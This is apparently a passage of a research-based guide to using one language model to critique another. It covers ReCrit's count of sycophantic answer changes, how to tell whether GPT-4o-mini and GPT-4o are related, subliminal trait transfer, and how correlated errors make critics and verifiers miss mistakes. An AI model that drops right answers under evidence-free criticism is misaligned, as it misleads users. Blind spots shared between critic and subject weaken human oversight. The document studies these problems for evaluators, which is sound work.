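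A subject can also fail in the opposite way, by abandoning a right answer after an unsound objection. *Feedback Friction* could not measure this, because only wrong answers received feedback. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, counted both kinds of change by sorting each question into one of four transitions:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Name in *ReCrit* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction |
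| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy |
| Right | Right | Robustness |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary |

Their feedback used stock phrases that challenged the answer, asked the subject to check it, or agreed with it. The phrases contained no evidence about the question, so any change of answer came from the subject reconsidering the question or reacting to the tone.

Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, answered 51.2% of 172 biomedical questions correctly at first and 48.8% after the feedback. It corrected 8 wrong answers and changed 12 right ones to wrong ones. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the model still gave up about one in seven of its right answers without any evidence against them. On chemistry and earth science questions, it corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

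Results for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B illustrate why evaluators should count repaired and spoiled answers separately. Its average accuracy over three science tests rose by only 0.1 points after feedback, because it repaired 2.8% of the answers and spoiled 2.7%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues then trained it with rewards for repairing answers and penalties for spoiling them. Repairs rose to 13.5%, while spoiled answers rose only to 4.6%.

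How readily the subject revises its answers when criticised affects the loop as much as the critic's ability does. A subject that rarely revises will fix few wrong answers but also spoil few right ones, so a critic that raises many false alarms does less damage. If the subject revises readily, its accuracy rises more with a good critic and falls more with a bad one.

### A pilot test

Because results depend on the task and on the pair of models, evaluators should test the pair they intend to use. A pilot takes four steps:

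1. Run the subject on about 500 questions from the intended task that have known answers, and save every response. A subject with 80% accuracy will give about 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones. Its own mistakes make a better test than planted errors, which may be easier to spot.
2. Have the critic comment on all 500 answers, without the answer key and with the same prompt and settings as in the real loop. Calculate the miss rate from the wrong answers and the false-alarm rate from the right ones.
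3. Send the comments to the subject, score the revisions and count the four transitions.
4. Have the subject revise the same first answers without a critique, and count the transitions again. Only the difference between the two sets of results is due to the critic.

With the rates from the first worked example, step 3 would give these counts:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
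| First answer wrong (100) | 20 | 80 |
| First answer right (400) | 388 | 12 |

Suppose that, in a pilot with 500 questions, the loop corrects 20 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 12 of the 400 right ones. The number of right answers rises to 408, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. This would not be statistically significant, because a difference that small could easily be chance. The evaluator would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size. A pilot with 500 can identify a poor critic, such as one that objects to only five of the 100 wrong answers, but it can't confirm that a slightly helpful critic improves the results.

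The error rates are uncertain too. If the critic objects to 40 of the 100 wrong answers, its true detection rate probably lies between 31% and 50%. If it objects to 40 of the 400 right answers, its true false-alarm rate probably lies between 7% and 13%.

When the net effect is poor, the counts help to locate the cause. A high miss rate means the critic either is too weak to find the errors or makes the same mistakes as the subject. Telling these apart requires comparing it with critics from other model families.

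If the critic catches many errors but the subject repairs few, the evaluator can give the critic the answer key, as Jiang and colleagues did, and repeat step 3. A sharp rise in repairs would mean the original comments were inadequate. If repairs barely rise, the subject is probably ignoring the comments or can't solve the problems even with help, and a better critic won't help much. Reading about 50 comments by hand will also show whether the critic objects for the right reasons.

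If the subject changes many right answers to wrong ones, the evaluator can replace the critic's comments with a stock challenge like those in *ReCrit*. If the subject spoils just as many answers after the stock challenge, it is reacting more to being challenged than to the content of the comments. It then makes sense to change the revision prompt before changing the critic, for example by telling the subject to keep its answer unless the comment identifies a specific error.

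Evaluators should also calculate the rates separately for each type of question. A small critic may catch arithmetic errors and failures to follow instructions but make answers worse on questions that need specialist knowledge, and an average over all questions would hide this. With separate rates, evaluators could use the critic only for the types of question where it helps.

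## Finding out whether critic and subject are related

A critic with the same origin as the subject may have learned the same mistakes. Models with similar names can be related in several quite different ways, and OpenAI has confirmed few of these for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. People tend to assume the two have a common origin because they share a developer and have similar names.

### What "same family" can mean

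Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict large amounts of text. Later training often uses *preference data*, which are people's choices between answers, and a *reward model*, which learns from those choices to score new answers. Two models can share something at any of these stages.

The earlier example of a subject that names the wrong enzyme in a fluent paragraph shows what each relation could do to a critic.

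| Relation | What it could pass to the critic | Why the critic might accept the wrong enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | Policies, data filters and house style | No direct reason, but the developer may have reused data or weights |
| Overlapping pretraining data | Facts, gaps and common misconceptions | Both models learned from the same mistaken web pages |
| Same starting weights | Most of what the original model knew | Both models inherited the same wrong association |
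| Critic trained on the subject's outputs | Answers, phrasing and ways of reasoning | The critic learned the wrong enzyme from the subject |
| Shared preference data or reward model | Taste in answers | Both models learned that people like a confident, fluent paragraph |

Shared starting weights are probably the closest of these ties, because later training usually changes only a small part of a model's knowledge. Overlapping data is the hardest to avoid, because developers all draw on the public web. Shared preference data would affect the critic's tolerance for flaws more than its knowledge. Any of these ties could lead to shared mistakes, but only comparing the two models' answers can establish whether they make the same ones.

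### What OpenAI has published about GPT-4o-mini

At the launch, OpenAI said that GPT-4o-mini uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so both models split text into the same pieces, and that its knowledge ends in October 2023. OpenAI also said that the two models have the same built-in safety measures, and that it used what it learned from outside experts' tests of GPT-4o to improve both. This makes some overlap in their later training likely, although OpenAI did not identify any shared preference data or reward model. The models differed in at least one way, as GPT-4o-mini was the first model in the API with OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", a method that helps a model resist prompts that try to override its instructions.

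*Mini but Mighty*, an article on the launch, reports that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the architecture or training beyond this. The company told TechCrunch, however, that GPT-4o-mini was roughly the size of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If GPT-4o has more or wider layers, as its higher price suggests, GPT-4o-mini can't have started as a complete copy of it. OpenAI could have cut parts out of GPT-4o and trained the rest further, or pretrained the small model from scratch.

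Many people believe that OpenAI distilled GPT-4o-mini from GPT-4o, meaning that it trained the small model to imitate the large one, but without a statement from OpenAI, an evaluator should treat this as a guess. It is plausible because distillation is a common way to make small models, and a shared tokenizer makes it easier by letting the small model copy the probability that the large one gives to each possible next token. But a developer would probably reuse a good tokenizer anyway, and OpenAI did not mention distillation when it announced the model.

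### When names mislead

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is related to two model families. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made it by training a model from Alibaba's Qwen line on answers from its own DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) list it under DeepSeek in *Chain-of-Models*, a study of models that audit other models' judgements. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by their behaviour instead and found the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models close to Qwen's own. This model would therefore be closely related to a Qwen subject, even if someone chose it as an outside critic.

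Researchers' definitions of a model family can also mislead. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* separates base and post-trained models because they often behave very differently. It therefore puts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct in a different family from the base model that supplied its weights, but in the same family as the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose weights have a separate origin. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, count a fine-tuned model as related to its base.

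The DeepSeek-R1 family in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* presumably consists of distilled models built on Qwen and Llama, since no model in the study exceeds 72 billion parameters and the original R1 has 671 billion. Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs would then be pairs of related models.

Models launched together aren't always closely related either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presents GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as one series, with the same knowledge cutoff of June 2024. But according to an automatic summary on TubeGraph of an interview with OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass, the standard model received a "mid-train" update, which is extra training on an existing pretrained model, while OpenAI ran new pretraining for mini and nano. The existing model was probably GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4.1 is more closely related to GPT-4o than to GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o-mini may have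 had its own pretraining too, but how OpenAI trained a later series is weak evidence of that.

Wu and colleagues tested how well you can guess whether two open models are related by checking whether the same organisation released them. Half of their pairs had a documented relation and half were chosen at random. The guess was right for 59% of pairs, little better than chance. It missed two-thirds of the documented relations, since people often fine-tune and publish other organisations' models.

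### Model cards and tests on weights

A *model card*, the description that a developer publishes with a model, is the easiest evidence to get. For an open model, it often includes the name of the base model and some of the training data, but it can be vague. Wu and colleagues point out that the cards for the open models Vicuna and Orca 2 include the fact that they come from Llama but not which version.

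Documentation can even be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, needed small models with different random starting weights. They found that a set released for this purpose did not use different ones, so they had to retrain two models themselves.

If both models are open, an evaluator can compare their weights directly. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before pretraining, so two models initialized separately should show almost no correlation between corresponding weights, even after training on the same text, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its original. Wu and colleagues describe a test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that uses these correlations. Wu's group also ran its own behavioural method on eight models from Zhu's work, four related to Llama 2 and four independent, and the method separated the two groups in the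 same way.

Tests that compare models' weights work poorly across different architectures, so they may be unable to compare a small critic with a larger subject from the same family. They also can't detect distillation into a model with its own random start, because the student copies the teacher's behaviour and not its weights. Users can't run these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI hasn't released either model's weights.

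### Measuring distance from behaviour

With closed models, an evaluator can only compare what they write. Wu and colleagues' method, which they call LLM-DNA, does this in four steps:

1. Send the same 600 prompts to each model, 100 from each of six public datasets.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
3. Join a model's 600 lists into one long vector and multiply it by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it to 128 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between models.
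4. Calculate the distance between two models' vectors.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 305 open models and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier was 92–93% accurate at identifying whether two models were related. Accuracy was 95% when the prompts were strings of random words, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the choice of questions.

The test was easier than the problem an evaluator faces with GPT-4o-mini. Its unrelated pairs were chosen at random, and it is easier to tell a fine-tuned copy from a random unrelated model than to tell a distilled model from one that merely had similar training data. Each test set was also small, with only about 33 pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that many of the classifier's false positives are real but undocumented relations, such as those between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Their examples also include pairs with no obvious connection,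 such as Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Wang and colleagues used the method on nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The GPT models were 0.045–0.065 from the Qwen models, as close as pairs within a family. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 was 0.103–0.145 from every other model. The largest Qwen model was 0.065 from both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 0.070 from Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and 0.121 from Kimi.

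By this measure, changing from a GPT critic to a Qwen one would add hardly any distance. Models from different developers may have come to behave alike, but the distances rest on five prompts, compared with 600 in the original method, so one unusual answer accounts for a fifth of a model's vector. Five ordinary questions may not separate capable models at all, and Kimi's distance could partly reflect how it formats its answers. Distance also doesn't measure quality, since Kimi was a poor auditor in the same study.

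An evaluator who wants a more reliable figure can repeat the measurement with several hundred prompts from the intended task. Each model should answer every prompt twice, to give a baseline distance between two sets of answers from the same model. The baseline matters because Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model on ten examples moved it by 0.69, while fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. Ten examples should change a model little, so much of the measured distance may be chance variation between answers.

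The comparison also needs a few small models from other developers. If GPT-4o-mini is clearly closer to GPT-4o than those models are, the two are probably related, but the distance doesn't show whether the cause is distillation, similar data or shared preference training.

### Subliminal learning

Training one model on another's output provides another kind of evidence. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia,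 students in Cloud and colleagues' study named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

The usual explanation is that the student and teacher started from the same weights, so a change that makes the student better at predicting the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other traits, such as a liking for cats. Scientific American compares a network to pins joined by strings, where pulling one string towards the teacher's position drags others along. If the two models' weights are unrelated, there is no particular reason for the same change to affect those other traits.

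Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Traits mostly failed to pass between different models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each picked up preferences from the other's numbers. Cloud and colleagues cite the interview with Pokrass as evidence that these two share starting weights, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not. The experiment therefore supports her account and contradicts the relationships implied by the product names. Nief and colleagues do not include GPT-4o-mini in their list of OpenAI models.

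Newer results make the experiment less useful as a test of relatedness. Tang and colleagues repeated it with small open models, mostly of 160 million parameters. For each pair of models, they counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
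| Same random start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits could pass between models that share no weights, though far more weakly. Models that start from the same random weights are also less closely related than models built from the same pretrained model, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be. In a second set of models, sharing training text helped traits pass at least as much as sharing the random starting weights.

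Studies of larger models are split. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), after training on numbers generated by a Qwen model, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57–80%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. A student identical to its teacher improved by 16.8 points, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron line scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

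A strong effect is thus good evidence of shared weights, but a weak or absent one is little evidence against them. The effect can fail to appear even when teacher and student are the same model, as happened with Ministral in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Nief and colleagues found that it often vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing, or when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. For most evaluators, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on GPT-4o's numbers would take more effort than the answer is worth.

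A critic's weights stay fixed while it reads the subject's answers, so any subliminal learning would have happened during development. In a further experiment by Tang and colleagues, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a shared origin gave no consistent advantage. If OpenAI did distil GPT-4o-mini from GPT-4o, the smaller model could have picked up some of GPT-4o's preferences even if the two share no weights. The experiment doesn't show whether factual errors spread as easily as a preference for bears.

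### A record of relations

Evaluators can write down what they know about a pair before testing it, with the evidence for each entry. "Unknown" should stay in the record as it is, because a lack of published information doesn't make two models independent. For GPT-4o-mini as critic and GPT-4o as subject, the record looks like this:

| Relation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | Known | OpenAI released both |
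| Same tokenizer | Known | OpenAI's launch announcement |
| Overlapping pretraining data | Likely | Same developer, released two months apart |
| Shared preference data or reward model | Likely | Same safety measures, but OpenAI has not named any shared data |
| Same starting weights | Unknown | A full copy is improbable given the likely difference in size, but OpenAI could have reused parts |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on GPT-4o's outputs | Unknown | Widely believed, but not in the launch announcement |

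The record applies only to this critic and subject. If the evaluator replaces GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna, every row except the first needs to be checked again.

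## Shared errors: when the critic passes mistakes it would make itself

A critic will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. How often this happens depends on how accurate the critic is and whether it gets the same questions wrong as the model it critiques. Models with a common origin are more likely to share errors, but models from different developers also fail on many of the same questions.

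### How overlap raises the miss rate

Suppose the subject answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong (20%), and the critic, answering the same questions alone, gets 300 wrong (30%). If the two models' errors are independent, the critic's 30% error rate also applies to the 200 questions the subject got wrong, so both models fail on 60 questions.

The overlap is larger if both models tend to fail on the same questions. Let p and q be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent:

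share of questions both get wrong = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With a correlation of 0.4, this gives 0.06 + 0.4 × √(0.16 × 0.21) = 0.133, or 133 questions. The critic would then get 133 of the subject's 200 wrong answers wrong too, which is 67%. Other correlations give these shares:

| Correlation | Subject's wrong answers that the critic would also get wrong | Subject's right answers that the critic would get wrong |
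|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 16% |
| 0.76 | 100% | 13% |

The table stops at 0.76 because at that value the critic fails on every question the subject fails on, so the overlap can't grow further.

The middle column is the critic's miss rate only if the critic misses every error it would make itself and catches all the others. Neither assumption is quite true. A critic that would get an exact total wrong can still reject a wrong sum by rounding the numbers. If the subject names one wrong enzyme and the critic would have named another, the critic will probably reject the answer, although its suggested correction will be wrong too. But a critic that would name the right enzyme itself may still accept a fluent explanation of the wrong one. The 67% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

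Overlap also has a small benefit, as the last column shows. If the critic objects to every right answer that it would have got wrong, a correlation of 0.4 reduces its false alarms from 240 to 167. But this reduction doesn't make up for the extra errors the critic misses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the subject repairs half of the wrong answers that draw an objection and spoils 30% of the right ones that do. With independent errors, the loop repairs 70 answers and spoils 72, so the number of right answers barely changes. With a correlation of 0.4, it repairs 33 and spoils 50, a net loss of 17 right answers.

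### Checking within a family and across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested whether models are worse at checking answers from related models. It covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks: Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems and four tests of general or specialist knowledge. Models answered the questions and also acted as verifiers. Each verifier was prompted to act as a teacher who reads a student's answer, reasons step by step and declares the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers averaged the results separately for models checking their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families.

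Their main measure is *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

The solver is the model that answers the questions, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In principle, a system reaches this accuracy if the solver keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer, provided the solver has some chance of getting each question right. Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and m its miss rate, which the study calls the false positive rate:

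precision = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × m)

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers. If the verifier also accepts 50% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right and 20 wrong. Its precision is 73%, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60%. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, it accepts 8 instead of 20, and precision rises to 87%, a gain of 27 points. The gain more than doubles, although the share of correct verdicts rises only from 74% to 86%.

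The researchers checked this measure on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. It predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. In a self-critique loop, however, the subject revises its answer instead of starting again until the verifier accepts one. With the same repair and spoiling rates as before, the two verifiers in the example would add about 8 and 14 points to a loop, which are smaller gains, but the miss rate still makes a large difference.

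Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own results. More accurate verifiers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest families in the study, gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

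To test whether similarity explained this, the researchers compared the solutions of 12 models using an embedding model, much as LLM-DNA does. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong trend. A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, showed the same pattern for wrong answers. But on that measure, gains within families rose very slightly with similarity, so the evidence that similarity reduces the gain comes mainly from pairs in different families.

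Besides shared errors, self-checking may give poor results because some models already check their work while they answer. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected every mistake it can find, checking again will add little. This explanation works less well for related models, which haven't yet seen the answer, unless they overlook the same mistakes.

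The averages also don't hold the solver's accuracy constant. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises accuracy by 27 points for a solver that starts at 60%, but by less than 8 points for one that starts at 90%. The strongest families were mostly paired with weaker solvers outside their own family, so their gains there may be larger partly because there were more errors to remove. The miss rates don't depend on the number of errors, although a weaker solver's mistakes may be easier to notice.

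All four DeepSeek models in the study are built on Qwen, so in half of the similarity experiment's 108 cross-family pairs, both models are either Qwen models or built on one. If this relatedness raises the miss rate, including these pairs would make the advantage of an outside verifier look smaller than it is.

Counting base and post-trained versions as separate families matters less, because the main comparisons used only post-trained models. But it does affect the study's claim that reasoning training makes models better at checking other families, since that comparison counts a trained Qwen3 model checking its own base version as cross-family.

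The study's largest gap for someone choosing a critic is that it scored only the verifiers' verdicts. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning, but no solver used it to revise an answer. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a commercial flagship model and a smaller model from the same family.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

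Similar wording is only indirect evidence of similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the models' answers instead. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. An existing measure called *error consistency* does this. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

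- chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)
- error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The subject and critic in the first example have accuracies of 80% and 70%, so they would agree on 62% of questions by chance. With a correlation of 0.4 they agree on 76.7%, which gives an error consistency of 0.39.

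The weakness of this measure is that it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts agreement only when both models choose the same option. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a confident choice counts for more than a near tie. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes. If a model's probabilities aren't available, an evaluator can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. On questions with four options, if the two models in the example chose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint errors, their CAPA would be 0.32.

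Goel and colleagues then had nine open models check 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated the similarity scores from the chosen options. The checkers saw only the free-text answers and judged each one right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right compared with 41%.

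Some of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate checkers. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60–0.65 for the four checkers with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for the three with 70 billion or more. Small models therefore seem more prone to this problem when used as critics. The scores count every accepted answer, right or wrong, so they don't separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of a preference for familiar text.

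The same paper found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. The weaker model presumably had some knowledge that the stronger one lacked, and a small critic also needs such knowledge to help.

### Who makes the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

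| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

We can use these figures to improve the estimate for the first example. Suppose the critic objects whenever its own answer differs from the subject's. With a correlation of 0.4, it also gets 67% of the questions the subject gets wrong incorrect. If it picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it misses 40% of the subject's errors. If errors were independent and wrong options were chosen at random, it would miss only 10%. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would choose the same one more often than they would by chance.

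Kim and colleagues then calculated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, which includes commercial models, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models with average accuracy chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time.

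More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. This could be because the questions they still get wrong contain a particularly tempting wrong option or have the wrong answer in the answer key. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies predate the current flagship models, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

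Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator uses one model's answers as the answer key. Models weaker than the one supplying the key scored too high, especially related models, because wrong answers passed whenever both models had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low, because the key was wrong on some questions that they got right. A small critic judging a stronger subject is in the second situation. In the running example, the critic would agree with about 71% of the subject's answers, although 80% are right. It would still pass 40% of the wrong ones, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a critic is free of shared errors.

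Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models, including GPT-4o-mini, rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with people's. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with each other at roughly 0.65, and models from the same developer were not clearly more alike than models from different developers. People disagree about CVs too, so some of these deviations may be differences of opinion rather than errors.

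### Different developers, similar errors

In the Helm data, text-unicorn, a Google model, and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The figure for two Llama models, one a vision model built from the other's line, was 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects text-unicorn and Palmyra. A match this close is very unlikely between models that were developed separately, but we can't tell from the answers alone what the connection is. An evaluator who chose one to check the other because they came from different companies would have had almost no protection against shared errors.

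Larger models from different developers also resemble each other in some tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of a yes for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Pair | Correlation between errors |
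|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

The models could have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. The average correlation barely changed, going from 0.77 to 0.78.

These figures probably make the models look more alike than they are, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters answer 50% to every question. Their errors are +0.5 whenever the event doesn't happen and −0.5 whenever it does, so the errors have a correlation of 1, even though neither forecaster knows anything about the questions. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but those are comparable only if the studies defined errors the same way.

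All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A model that leans towards "yes" may therefore miss that another model's forecast is too high, even if different developers made them. But forecasting is unlike checking a calculation, and the models in this study gave only a number, without reasoning, and could not comment on one another's answers. The correlations are a reason to test a critic from another developer for shared errors, but they don't show how many it will miss.

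### When a relative's mistakes are useful

If small and large models in a family fail in similar ways, a small one might help to predict where the large one will go wrong. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions with known answers.
2. GPT-4o-mini labels the types of error in each wrong answer, such as a misread problem or a mistake in the algebra, and writes a critique.
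3. When a large model from the same family faces a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these wrong answers with their critiques.

The large model reads criticism of other answers before it writes its own. In the simpler version of the method, which gave the best results, the examples show the most common types of error in the family.

Small and large models in the same family were prone to similar types of errors. Wu, He and colleagues ranked the error types by frequency and compared the rankings. The correlation between an individual small model and the largest one in its family was 0.74 to 0.84. Combining three small models raised the correlation to 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. Between the two families, it was only 0.43 to 0.46.

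The next table gives the average scores on three sets of mathematics problems, depending on which examples the large model received.

| Large model | Five ordinary worked examples | Mistakes from the other family | Mistakes from its own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Mistakes from the same family helped most, but mistakes from the other family still gave more than half of that improvement. The method was only slightly better than its strongest competitor, usually a vote among five answers. With Qwen2.5-72B, it scored 84.0% on the MATH test and the vote scored 83.2%, a statistically significant difference. On the three competition sets, the differences were well within the range of chance. But the method needed only one call to the large model instead of five.

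Wu, He and colleagues' results support studying a model family's typical failures, but not choosing a critic from the same family. The small Qwen and Llama models only supplied mistakes. The answer key identified which answers were wrong, and GPT-4o-mini, from a different family, explained why they were wrong. A small Qwen model reviewing the same answers without a key might have accepted many of them.

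Similar profiles also don't prove that two models in a family fail on the same questions, only that they have common weaknesses. Both might make a sign error in one problem out of 20, but in different problems, so each could catch the other's mistakes. The miss rate depends on whether the common weaknesses affect the same answers.

The study has some encouraging evidence about GPT-4o-mini as a critic. On 100 examples, its error labels agreed with people's labels almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.74 compared with 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its prompt stated that the solutions were wrong, so, like GPT-4.1 mini in *Feedback Friction*, it was explaining known errors, which is a different skill from finding them. An evaluator could try to combine the two skills by listing the subject family's common failures in the critic's prompt, though Wu,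 He and colleagues did not test this.

### Critics that do better on their own work

A model might also be good at finding its own mistakes because it has learned which mistakes it tends to make. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*. They collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that six models wrote about audio recordings, identified the wrong steps with help from human reviewers, and had 11 models look for them. The 11 included the six that wrote the reasoning, so the researchers could compare how well each of those six checked its own work and other models' work.

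Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own reasoning. The other four did worse, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, which were the best open models at finding errors overall. Similarly, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves.

Zhao and colleagues' gap compares each model's results on different texts without correcting for how difficult those texts are, and some models' errors may be harder for any model to find. If Step-Audio-R1 makes subtler mistakes than the other five, it will score worse on its own reasoning even if it has no particular blind spot for them. Phi-4-Multimodal may likewise look good at checking itself because its mistakes are obvious. To distinguish blind spots from differences in difficulty, one would need to test whether other models also struggle with the same reasoning.

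The results also concern a model reviewing its own work rather than that of a larger related model, and many of the errors came from mishearing the recording. They show that reviewing its own work doesn't always make a model a worse critic, but they give little reason to expect GPT-4o-mini to be especially good at finding GPT-4o's errors.

### Does a weaker relative share fewer errors than an equal one?

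A weaker critic makes more mistakes in total, which increases the overlap with the mistakes of the model it checks. A small critic may still make some different mistakes from a larger model in the same family, because the two differ in what they know. The next table compares critics for a model that gets 20% of questions wrong.

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | Subject's errors that the critic would also get wrong |
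|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the subject | 20% | 0.40 | 52% |
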